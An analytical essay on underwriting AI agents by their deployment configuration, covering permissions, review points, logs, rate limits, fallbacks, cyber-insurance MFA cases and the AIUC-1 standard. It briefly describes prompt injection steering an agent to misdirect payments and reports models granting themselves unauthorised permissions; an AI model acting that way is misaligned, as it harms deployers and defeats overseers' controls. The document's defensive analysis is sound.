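# Deployment configuration as the inspectable layer of AI risk

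## What an insurer can check in an AI deployment

AI insurance covers losses caused when a business's AI system does something wrong, such as paying a false invoice, deleting records or leaking a customer's file. The buyer is usually the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own business or product. The underlying model usually comes from the developer that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many of these systems are now agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, gives an example of a claim in which an agent approves $50,000 in payments that it should not have.

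Most existing insurance cover for AI is unintentional. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary cyber and liability policies that never mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude that exposure. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, American state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. They have to underwrite each customer, which means deciding whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price, so they need to know something about the customer's AI system.

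An insurer could look at the model's disposition or at the deployment configuration. The disposition is the model's tendency, which comes from its training, to act in a certain way in a given situation. The deployment configuration is the set of settings and procedures that the deployer puts around the model. These determine what the system may access, which actions need a person's approval, what it records, how fast it may act and what happens when it fails.

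An insurer with access to an AI deployment can read its settings, test them and name them in a contract. It can't check the model's dispositions this way, because they show only in behaviour, and only in the situations that happen to come up. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. The insurer can't learn from any document whether a customer with a clever story could talk the agent into refunding $40,000. But if the payment system refuses any refund above $200 from the agent's account, the insurer knows that no single refund will reach $40,000, whatever the model is disposed to do, and the contract can rely on that limit. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, has announced for January 2027. The policy responds when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required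 approval. Such wording is workable only if someone has recorded what the system was authorised to do.

### Why the model resists inspection

Deployers mostly rent models that stay on the developer's servers, and send requests to them over the internet. CSIS points to an endorsement from the insurer AXA XL that covers companies running their own generative models but excludes users of third-party services such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can check training data and validation work only when the customer controls the model. Even with that access, the underwriter could not be sure how the model would behave. Anthropic has full access to its own models, yet it concedes in its stock-market disclosures that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", a line quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

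An insurer can use outside tests as a substitute, though Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges cover for insurers themselves, judged in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", according to a report quoted by Insurance Thought Leadership. Most such tests are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives the most detailed reasoning. A model that scores well on controlled tasks can still invent facts or misread an instruction in a way that leads to a lawsuit. Developers increasingly train on the benchmark material, which raises scores without making models more reliable. Tuning to the same narrow tests also makes models more alike, and nobody measures whether they would fail together. A deployed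 system may also meet a practically infinite range of inputs. Scores have bunched near the ceiling, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about 98 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, so they give an underwriter little basis for distinguishing between customers.

Gallagher Re's other complaint concerned Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to vetted partners. Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, told Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." This is the weaker of the two complaints, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos and published its findings, and an ordinary deployer is unlikely to be running a restricted model.

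A test result applies only to the version tested, and Global Reinsurance lists repeat testing "over time as models are updated" among the things Gallagher Re wants. Past claims, which insurers usually rely on, also become outdated. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, so a table of last year's losses describes systems that customers no longer run.

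An insurer can still learn something about a model by testing it. Insurers often underwrite AI policies on simulated runs that estimate the likelihood of errors, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls "a de facto audit of the underlying tech". Munich Re has sold AI performance cover since 2018, and the policy pays if the model's accuracy falls below an agreed figure. Trout and colleagues would go further and use two kinds of test in place of the missing claims tables: performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails at tasks like its real ones, and red teaming, in which testers try to break it and see how bad the damage gets. All these methods use a sample of a model's behavior to estimate how it tends to behave. Sampling works well for a mortgage-screening tool with a fixed form as input and a countable error rate, and much less well for an agent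 that reads whatever arrives by email. Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration of the whole chain, from a test signal to the frequency of losses to their cost. An insurer can therefore estimate a model's tendencies but can't inspect them directly, and the test results become more out of date with every update.

### Five controls and the evidence for them

Trout and colleagues list what an underwriter should ask about an AI agent, and five of the items appear in nearly every account of deployment risk.

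Permission scope is the set of data, tools and actions that a system can use with its credentials, the digital keys that identify it to other software. An insurer can check the scope against the access list, which should be exported from the service that issued the credentials rather than copied from the customer's policy manual. A careful inspector also has the agent's account attempt something that isn't on the list, to confirm that the service refuses. Narrow permissions make losses both rarer and smaller, since some harmful actions fail and the others reach less data or money. Limits on what the agent can read also matter because of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in that material to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. Trout and colleagues report a rule of thumb, the "rule of two", that would allow an agent at most two of three powers: to process untrusted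 input, to access non-public data, and to communicate externally or make material changes inside the company. An underwriter can check compliance from the access list and a list of the agent's data sources, without assessing how susceptible the model is to prompt injection.

A human review point is a step at which the system must wait for a person's approval. It lowers the frequency of harm because the reviewer stops some harmful actions. An insurer can check the approval records for what the agent proposed, who answered, how long they took, and how often they refused. Trout and colleagues ask for override rates for this reason. Ten thousand approvals without one refusal could come from a very good agent or from a reviewer who has stopped reading, and an insurer can't tell which from the records alone. An inspector can find out by putting an improper payment in the queue and seeing whether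 the reviewer refuses it.

Logs are stored records of what the system received, did and was allowed to do. To test them, the insurer picks a day and the deployer must produce the full record, from incoming request to final action, from storage the agent cannot alter. Logs don't prevent incidents, but they can reduce losses if a person or an alarm is watching them and steps in early. Otherwise, they help afterwards in deciding who pays. Many insurers would like to exclude losses that begin with a fault in the developer's model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues call such exclusions unenforceable without logs, since nobody could otherwise tell a model's fabrication from the deployer's own configuration error. AXA XL's head of cyber claims for North America described a similar difficulty at a conference, saying that after a breach an insurer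 may never know for certain whether AI played a part, according to Fakti.bg's *Застрахователи спорят кой ще носи отговорността за риска при изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report.

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take, or how much money it may handle, in a given time. Suppose the refund agent may pay out $200 at a time and $2,000 a day. If it goes wrong on a Friday night and nobody looks until Monday morning, the shop loses a few thousand dollars. A rate limit therefore reduces the size of losses but does little to reduce their frequency. It doesn't help when a single action causes all the harm, such as a command that deletes a database. The convincing evidence is a record showing that the limit has been triggered, in a test or in service, and what the system did next.

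The last item to check is the fallback procedure, which takes over when the system fails, such as a stop switch, a backup, or a handover to staff. It also limits the size of a loss. The inspector can verify a backup through a restore test, in which staff rebuild the system from it and record how long that took and how much came back. For a stop switch, the inspector should ask for the time between pressing it and the agent's last action. The inspector should also compare the backup's location with the agent's permissions, because a backup that the agent can delete offers no protection against it. Some losses, such as a leaked medical file, have no fallback.

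Together, the five reduce the cost of failures more than they reduce how often failures happen. Only permissions and review points make failures much less frequent, mostly by blocking actions the model has already chosen.

### Access to the evidence

The discussion so far assumes that insurers can inspect a deployment, which CSIS disputes. It says insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or "whether claimed risk controls actually exist". It cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and found that they gathered little data on that use. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic reason AI is hard to insure, and expects the other problems to be easier to fix once it is resolved.

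Cyber insurers partly got around a similar problem by scanning their customers' systems from outside for open ports and expired certificates. Proeve doubts that this method would work for AI deployments. A scan of a public chatbot may show something about its resistance to prompt injection, but nothing about the agent's authority, its data flows or the thresholds for human approval. Both parties also have reasons to avoid internal inspection. Customers fear that an insurer will use internal data against them in a claim dispute, and an insurer that finds a weakness and fails to act on it may itself face a claim. Insurers are left with attestation, the customer's own statement that a control is in place.

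Trout and colleagues are far more hopeful. They note that property insurers already price the slope of the land and the density of the brush around a house, and they call an agent's basic characteristics "inherently more confirmable." The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents, so he has an interest in the answer, as the report discloses. The two positions are compatible, because CSIS describes what insurers see today, while Trout and colleagues describe what insurers could see if customers, cloud companies and developers let them. Limited access, cost and mistrust keep insurers from seeing a configuration, and a contract can address these by making inspection a condition of cover. Such a clause would not work for a disposition, because the developer has no measurement of it to share.

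Verifying a setting shows only how the system was configured on the day of the check. Customers alter their deployments between the start of a policy and its renewal, and an annual questionnaire misses changes made in between. This favours a continuous feed from the system over a yearly visit, and narrow jobs over open-ended ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a June 2026 paper that ties cover to controls an auditor can check before any loss, limits its method to roles with specified tasks and permissions and recommends that insurers wait on the rest.

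### The comparison with electrical wiring

Insurers have dealt before with a technology they did not understand. When electricity brought new fire hazards into buildings, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment and certify what passed. Installation was handled separately. The National Fire Protection Association, which fire underwriters founded two years later, drafted the model wiring code, local governments adopted it by ordinance, and inspectors checked the work. Insurers kept pressure on communities by grading how strictly each one enforced its codes and setting premiums to match. Equipment standards and the installation code also influenced each other. Underwriters Laboratories investigated a breaker that cuts the current when it detects a dangerous arc and issued a standard for it in 1996, and the electrical code required the breaker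 three years later.

An insurer of that period could rely on a laboratory to test the appliance and an inspector to check the wires. For AI, only the inspection is available in a roughly similar form. A certified toaster did not change after the laboratory tested it, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a deployment overnight without changing any permissions or limits. Certification of agents exists and includes repeated tests, but Trout and colleagues, who favour it, concede that the electrical analogy is weakest on the pace of change.

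### A formula for the loss

A simple formula separates what the configuration governs from what it leaves to the model:

Expected yearly loss = N × a × f × L

N is the number of tasks the system performs in a year, a is the chance per task that the model attempts a harmful action, f is the chance that the controls fail to stop it, and L is the average loss when they fail. The model's disposition affects a. The configuration mainly affects f and L, but it can also lower a by keeping the model away from situations that provoke harmful actions, for example by preventing an agent from reading mail from strangers.

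In a hypothetical deployment, a company's agent performs 100,000 tasks a year and attempts something harmful once in every 10,000, or ten times a year. The controls miss one in five attempts, which leaves two losses. At $50,000 each, the expected yearly loss is $100,000. If the company narrows the agent's permissions so that the average loss falls to $5,000, the expected yearly loss falls to $10,000. The insurer can confirm that the permissions are narrower by reading an access list.

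If the permissions instead stay wide and the developer ships an update that multiplies *a* by five, the expected loss rises to $500,000, even though no setting has changed since the inspection.

| Invented case | a | f | L | Expected yearly loss (N = 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Narrower permissions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
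| Model update, wide permissions | 5 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Model update, narrower permissions | 5 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The last row is the best argument for the configuration approach. With tight permissions, even the worse model costs half of what the better one cost at the start, and the insurer did not need to know which model it was insuring. But if the insurer had set the premium before the update, it would still have charged only a fifth of the right price.

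Testing could have caught the change only with a great many tasks, because harmful attempts are so rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks will produce no harmful attempts about nine times in ten. At five times that rate, it will still produce none about six times in ten. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful attempts, a, is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without one. The tasks must be representative of the real work, and the tester has to start again after each update. The other terms are easier to determine. Usage records give N, seeded tests of the review point give an estimate of f, and permissions and rate limits often cap L.

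The formula also treats the terms as independent, so it overstates how well the controls work. A model that starts to attempt more may also get better at getting past the controls. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic has described models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", and when that happens, f rises together with a. Two models with an identical set-up are also not necessarily equal risks. For that reason, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a small pilot with three models under one fixed contract, treats the identity of the model as an underwriting variable.

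An insurer with many customers also faces accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many of them at once. According to a count cited by Trout and colleagues, three developers supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses deploy. If 1,000 customers resembled the invented company and all used the same model, a single update would raise the insurer's expected yearly loss from $100 million to $500 million. Adding more customers would not help unless some of them used a different model.

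## Cyber insurance and multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data theft and computer outages, and it is the closest recent precedent for insuring AI by its configuration. Cyber underwriters could not predict which criminals would attack which customers, so they came to require a few security settings. The best known is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users give both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when they log in.

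MFA blocks one common route of attack. A criminal who has stolen an administrator's password can log in, move through the network and install ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files until the victim pays. With MFA switched on, the password alone is not enough to log in. In *Why Implement MFA Video Transcript*, the American insurer Travelers recommends MFA for remote access to the network, administrator accounts, and email that staff open from outside. An inspector can check each of these the same way in a hospital or a factory, by trying to log in with only a password.

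### How MFA became a condition of cover

Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread MFA much earlier, and blame competition for the delay. In a soft market, when cover is cheap and plentiful, an underwriter who demands tedious security work risks losing the customer to a rival who doesn't. Ransomware losses then drove premiums up abruptly in 2020 and 2021. According to JD Supra (2022), more insurers began to require MFA after an attack in May 2021 shut down Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States, for several days. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a security newsletter for the health sector, reported that prices had risen, insurers imposed strict preconditions and some had stopped selling cyber cover. Customers in that market had little room to refuse an insurer's security requirements.

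Trout and colleagues argue that reinsurers and oversight bodies should have set a minimum standard while the market was still soft, and that doing so might have reduced the surge in ransomware. Their argument depends on MFA preventing a large share of ransomware losses, which is a separate question from whether insurers could demand it.

At first, insurers checked for multi-factor authentication mostly by asking. Customers filled in a long questionnaire once a year, and some also signed a separate attestation. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurers have recently begun to scan customers' weaknesses and security controls continuously. New software firms made this possible, together with large cloud companies that already held much of the information. The cloud companies matter because a scan from the internet reaches only the outer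 edge of a network. The setting that requires a second factor for an internal administrator account is inside the customer's own systems, so an insurer needs access to those systems or to the cloud company's records to read it.

### Travelers and International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, bought a cyber policy from Travelers with a $1 million limit, effective 4 April 2022. The company's president had signed the application and a multi-factor authentication (MFA) attestation in March. According to the law firm Reed Smith's (2022) summary of Travelers' complaint, ICS had told Travelers that employees and third parties needed MFA to open email, connect to the network remotely and reach its servers and other internal systems.

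In May attackers got into an ICS server and launched ransomware. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS "only used MFA to protect its firewall", according to its court filing, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). The server had no MFA. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. It argued that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

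ICS conceded within eight weeks. On 26 August the two companies filed a joint stipulation declaring the policy "null and void, from its inception" (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own legal costs. The case ended with judgment for Travelers, according to the broker Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. Because ICS consented, no judge had to decide whether its statements were false, or whether its managers had lied or misunderstood the form. The suit shows that an insurer can use an attestation to escape a claim, but it settled no disputed point of law.

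The attestation served neither side well. Travelers had taken on a risk that it says it would have refused, and ICS lost its cover after the kind of attack it had bought the cover for. Travelers also had a warning, because ICS disclosed during the application that attackers had entered its systems in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, which is the kind of attack MFA is meant to stop. ICS said that it had since improved its security. Travelers could have asked for a demonstration. Trying to log in to a server with only a password would have tested the claim in a few minutes.

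An outside scan might have missed the problem because it would have reached the firewall first, and according to Travelers, the firewall was the only thing ICS had protected with MFA. More precise questions might not have helped either, since the form already had separate questions about MFA for different systems.

### The City of Hamilton

The dispute in Hamilton, Ontario, was over an exclusion in the city's policy rather than a statement in its application. On 25 February 2024, attackers entered through an internet-facing server and disabled about 80 percent of the city's network. ISACA's *How Assumptions Drive Up the Cost of Cyberattacks* attributes the entry to an exposed system with weak credentials. The attackers demanded about C$18.5 million. Hamilton refused to pay and restored most systems from backups that the attackers had failed to destroy. It could not recover a few systems,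 including fire department records and traffic signal management.

Hamilton's insurance policy excluded any loss whose root cause was the absence of MFA, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). The city had only partly introduced MFA, and the insurer denied its claim. Lawyers hired by the city reviewed the denial and agreed with the insurer, and the city took no further legal action, according to its July 2025 report to council, quoted in Hamilton Independent's *Hamilton cyberattack insurance claim denied due to policy exclusion*.

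The cost kept rising after the systems came back. City of Hamilton's *Cybersecurity Update* put the total at about C$7.4 million up to 24 July 2024. According to CP24's *Costs to deal with City of Hamilton ransomware attack climb* (2025), the city reported C$9.6 million that October and C$18.3 million up to 30 June 2025, of which more than C$14 million went to outside experts.

The claim that the insurer refused was for C$5 million, according to CHCH, a local television station, though news reports tend to present the whole C$18.3 million as the price of the refusal. If the insurer had paid in full, Hamilton would still have had to cover C$13.3 million. The claim was 27 percent of the total cost, close to the 28 percent of losses that, according to Trout and colleagues, insured businesses' policies cover in a typical breach. If the insurer was right about the root cause, the gap in MFA cost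 Hamilton far more through the attack itself than through the lost insurance.

Hamilton had several years to close that gap. A 2021 audit warned staff of critical weaknesses in the city's security, but its recommendations were still largely unimplemented when the attack came. Hamilton Independent's *Recommendations from 2021 remained largely unimplemented* reports that the city's Auditor General blamed a lack of resources, changes of leadership and weak institutional support. The insurer asked for MFA in late 2022. City councillor Brad Clark said the city knew in 2023 that it did not comply, and complained that staff had not told the council. The problem does not seem to have been widely understood even after the attack. The Public Record's *Hamilton Public Library says it is covered by city cyber insurance* (2024) reports that Hamilton's chief librarian told his board in April 2024 that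 the city's cyber insurance covered "a lot of the costs".

The exclusion protected the insurer's money for more than a year but did not get MFA installed. A financial incentive works only if it reaches someone with the authority and budget to respond, and in Hamilton it apparently reached only staff who had neither. A deadline might have worked better, with the insurer ending the cover if the city could not show by then that MFA was in place. The city has since introduced MFA and renewed its insurance.

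### Whether MFA reduces losses

Both cases are evidence that MFA blocks a route attackers use. In the 2020 attack on ICS, criminals used a stolen administrator login, and a second factor on that account would probably have stopped them at that point. Hamilton's insurer and the city's own reviewers blamed the 2024 breach on missing MFA. But an insurer can't estimate from two cases how much MFA would cut losses across thousands of customers, some of whom attackers would reach by other routes.

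Insurers can test whether MFA works by comparing customers' questionnaire answers with their later claims, but this comparison can overstate its effect. Careful companies are more likely to adopt MFA, and they are also more likely to install updates promptly, train their staff and close unused accounts. Companies with MFA may therefore have fewer breaches because of their other precautions.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, 500 careful and 500 careless. Each year 2 percent of the careful ones and 6 percent of the careless ones suffer a breach. MFA has no effect on breaches in this example, but 400 of the careful companies have it and only 100 of the careless ones do.

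| Invented example, MFA has no effect | Careful companies | Careless companies | Breaches per year | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 400 | 100 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2.8% |
| Without MFA | 100 | 400 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 5.2% |

In this example, companies without MFA suffer nearly twice as many breaches, even though MFA does nothing. If the insurer required every company to adopt it, there would still be 40 breaches a year. Now suppose MFA halves the risk. Companies with it would have 7 breaches and those without it 26, almost four times as many. Requiring MFA everywhere would cut the total from 33 to 20, a real benefit but a much smaller one than the raw comparison suggests.

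The raw answer would still help an insurer choose customers. In the first version of the example, an underwriter who accepts only companies with MFA gets better customers, because MFA is a sign of care. That advantage fades once every insurer requires MFA and careless companies install it to get cover. An insurer that wants to know what a requirement will achieve needs the causal effect.

False attestations bias the comparison in the other direction. ICS would have entered Travelers' records as a company with MFA that suffered a ransomware attack within two months. Enough such errors would make MFA look weaker than it is. Partial adoption has the same effect if the questionnaire allows only yes or no, since a company in Hamilton's position might tick either box.

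A better study would compare companies that adopted MFA only because an insurer required it with similar companies that faced no such demand. It would check directly whether MFA was turned on and count breaches that began with a stolen password separately. If MFA works as described, those breaches should fall and others should hardly change. A simple before-and-after comparison around 2021 cannot isolate MFA's effect, because insurers raised their prices and tightened other conditions at the same time. The study would also need claims data from many insurers. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers were slow to share theirs, and that major carriers set up a joint data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021.

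Estimates of total losses are too rough to fill the gap. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers between 1 and 10 percent of all cyber losses. They also compare $16 billion in worldwide premiums with total losses in the tens of trillions of dollars. Those figures can't all be for the same year, because covering even 1 percent of $10 trillion would require insurers to pay $100 billion, more than six times the premiums.

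Insurers' profits are weak evidence too. Trout says that loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, are well controlled for cyber insurance as a whole. But an insurer can lower its loss ratio by raising prices. If it collects $100 million and pays out $60 million, its ratio is 60 percent. If it then doubles its prices while customers and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 30 percent, even though no attacks have been prevented. Trout himself credits the well-controlled ratios to rough indicators of risk, such as company size and economic sector, which don't show whether a customer has MFA.

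### Schwarcz and Wolff against Trout

Trout wrote his essay in reply to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who had argued in the online journal Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Sceptics of regulation by insurance also point to moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risks once someone else bears the cost. Trout accepts that danger but replies that insurance can still reduce harm where companies already had too little reason to be careful.

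Trout gives the example of a fire-resistant roof, which also protects the neighbours, so the homeowner who pays for it gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from every house that does not burn, so it has more reason than any single owner to pay for prevention. He thinks AI developers are in the homeowner's position, because each pays the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the results.

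Trout uses cyber insurance to answer the objection that insurers cannot cope with a fast-changing technology. Insurers learned more about what their customers were doing through continuous scans, and he takes their agreement on multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack) as proof that lasting safeguards exist. Their agreement is good evidence that the industry believes in these controls and can require them, but the controls' effect on losses needs separate evidence, for the reasons above.

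His side has better figures from anaesthesia. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and American anaesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Anaesthesia changed in other ways over that period, so we can't credit the insurers with the whole improvement. But insurers in that programme learned from claims which practices mattered and then rewarded doctors for adopting them, which is roughly what Schwarcz and Wolff doubt AI insurers will do.

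Trout also concedes that insurers lose a key tool for rewarding care when premiums depend only on size and sector, although a company that does more business still pays more and so has some reason to limit its risk. He also describes cyber insurers providing lawyers who stop forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, since those findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's legal exposure, but the customer doesn't learn what failed. It is a serious problem for any insurer that wants to use experience to improve its list of required controls. Trout proposes legal remedies, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability.

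The two sides disagree less about cyber insurance than they seem to. Schwarcz and Wolff's claim is about pricing, whereas MFA spread because insurers required it. An insurer can refuse customers who lack MFA without knowing whether it cuts losses by 20 or 60 percent, but would need that number to set a fine-grained discount. The cyber record therefore gives Trout a reasonable case that insurers can raise a minimum standard, provided they check that customers meet it, but does little to show that they can set prices that reward each further improvement. His dispute with Schwarcz and Wolff is also mainly about AI developers. Deployers, with their ordinary business software and modest coverage limits, look more like the customers on whom insurers imposed MFA.

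### Agents with valid credentials

MFA keeps out people who should not have access, but a deployer gives an AI agent access on purpose. The agent holds working credentials for the company's email, payment system or database, or it acts inside a session that an employee has already opened with a second factor. If a prompt injection in an invoice leads the agent to send money to the wrong account, the payment system receives a valid request from an authorised user, so MFA does not stop the payment. MFA is still useful for the employees who administer the agent, because an intruder with their passwords could otherwise change its instructions or widen its permissions. It does not reduce the risk that a chatbot gives a customer bad advice.

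Trout and colleagues suggest permission scope as the equivalent of MFA. They want underwriters to agree on minimum standards for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The limit also covers tools and data the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software. They expect competition to delay these standards, as it delayed MFA.

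Least privilege is harder to write into an insurance policy than multi-factor authentication. Nearly every company should require a second factor on its accounts, and an underwriter can check whether each account does, whereas the right permissions depend on the job. An underwriter can verify from the access list that an AI agent may pay suppliers up to $10,000, but must still judge whether the customer needs it to. Even if the customer does need this, the agent can pay a fraudulent $9,000 invoice without exceeding its permissions.

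## The AIUC-1 standard for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in July 2025 to help businesses decide which agents to trust and insurers decide which to cover. Cyber insurers relied for years on customers' own statements that a control was in place, whereas under AIUC-1 an outside auditor examines the controls and testers attack the agent to see how it responds. The company modelled the standard on Moody's credit ratings and on SOC 2, a common audit of how software companies protect data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

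AIUC published the current text on 15 July 2026 and attached it to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The text has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some concern settings, others concern paperwork, and six call for outside tests of the agent at least every three months.

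### From a certificate to a policy

A certificate covers a named agent system, and the system's capabilities and environment determine which requirements apply. An auditor accredited by AIUC, such as the audit firm Schellman or the British standards body BSI, assesses the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

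ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents that answer phone calls, announced the first policy based on the certificate on 11 February 2026. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and that unnamed "leading insurers" offered cover based on the certification. TBPN Digest reports that the policy pays for financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the model) and data leaks. Munich Re's AI performance cover is years older, although TBPN Digest calls the ElevenLabs policy the world's first AI insurance policy. ElevenLabs claims only that it was the first company with cover backed by AIUC-1.

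The announcement doesn't give the policy's limit, price or exclusions, so an outsider can't tell how much risk the insurers took on. It also doesn't give the number of tests the agents failed. The tests average about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed every test in a category, the true failure rate under those test conditions could still be as high as 1 in 140, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 similar calls would produce about 70 failures. Testers try harder than ordinary callers to make an agent fail, so the rate in service may be far lower. It could be higher in situations the testers didn't think of.

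Another difficulty is that ElevenLabs runs a platform on which customers have built more than three million voice agents, each with its own instructions and connections. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover these agents' actions. Yet ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are only "up to 75% of the way towards certification", and cites a customer that needed four weeks to certify an agent for property enquiries. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured. An underwriter covering a customer's agent therefore needs to know whether anyone has examined that agent or only the platform it runs on.

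### The five controls in the standard

Each active requirement in AIUC-1 has a list of "shoulds", and most also have a list of "mays". The shoulds are probably the core of each requirement, since AIUC's submission calls human approval, one of the mays, a "supplemental" control. However, AIUC keeps the formal register of mandatory evidence online, separately from this text. Some whole requirements are also optional.

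The requirement closest to permission scope is B006, on unauthorised actions. The company should restrict the agent to approved services and tool servers, and raise an alert when it tries to reach anything else. An auditor can check this in the access settings and alert records. But the company decides what the agent is authorised to do, so an agent authorised to pay any supplier any amount stays within its scope when it does so.

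Under D003, which covers unsafe tool calls, a company should enforce "rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use". The evidence is again a configuration setting, but the text gives no figure for the limits or caps. A shop could cap its refund agent at $2,000 a day or $2 million a day and have a cap either way, so the underwriter has to ask for the amount of the cap as well as the certificate.

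The same requirement lists human approval for sensitive actions as optional, so a company can earn a certificate with an agent that never waits for approval. A company that does use human approval can show the auditor the approval setting and the records of past decisions. An insurer that wants a human review point must write it into the insurance policy.

Under E015, the company should log inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls. D003 adds a record of every tool call. AERF (2026), a proposed format for signed records of agents' actions, paraphrases the evidence for that record as the tool's name, version and host, the inputs, and the time. The auditor reads sample records and checks the settings that produce them.

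AIUC-1 makes protection against tampering optional (a "may"), although it matters a great deal in a disputed claim, where the customer holds the log and has money at stake. In the AERF format, which offers such protection, the software signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In AERF's demonstration, changing one digit of an insurance claim number makes the check fail. The method can't help if the company signs a false record.

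The fallback procedure has the weakest evidence, which is mainly a document. E001 requires the company to write a failure plan for security breaches, with a named person in charge, rules for notifying customers and regulators, and steps such as freezing the system. A user's ability to pause or stop the agent falls under a separate, optional requirement, and the July text does not mention backups. AIUC's recommendations to the Financial Stability Board go further, calling for staff to be able to pause or revoke an agent and for someone to test that the intervention works.

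| Control | Part of AIUC-1 | Status in the July 2026 text | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission scope | B006, unauthorised actions | Should | Setting |
| Human review point | D003, approval of sensitive actions | May | Setting and approval records |
| Log | E015, system activity | Should; tamper protection is a may | Setting and sample records |
| Rate limit | D003, transaction caps | Should, with no figure | Setting |
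| Fallback procedure | E001, failure plan | Should | Document |

An AIUC-1 audit would still have been clearly better than the form ICS signed for Travelers, because an outside auditor examines the evidence. But two insured companies could hold the same certificate and have very different maximum losses.

### The July 2026 revision for coding agents

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an online wiki entry. The July 2026 release contains two requirements for agents that write software. These agents create a risk that a phone agent doesn't, because their code keeps running after they finish. A flaw in the code may cause a loss months later at a company that never used the agent.

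A008 concerns passwords and other secrets. Suppose a programmer pastes a database password into a request, and the agent copies it into a file that the company later publishes. Anyone who finds the file can open the database. Under A008, the company should detect secrets in what users type, keep them out of generated code, and hold the credentials the agent needs in a dedicated, encrypted store. One suggested method is to fetch a credential only when the agent uses a tool, so it doesn't stay in the text the model reads.

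B010 concerns flaws in the code itself. The agent should use safe methods for database queries and log-ins, and the company should guard against dangerous packages, the ready-made software that programmers download. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the software behind it. One suggested safeguard is to check that a package exists before the agent includes it. This check won't help once an attacker has registered the name, which is presumably why B010 also mentions packages with misleading names.

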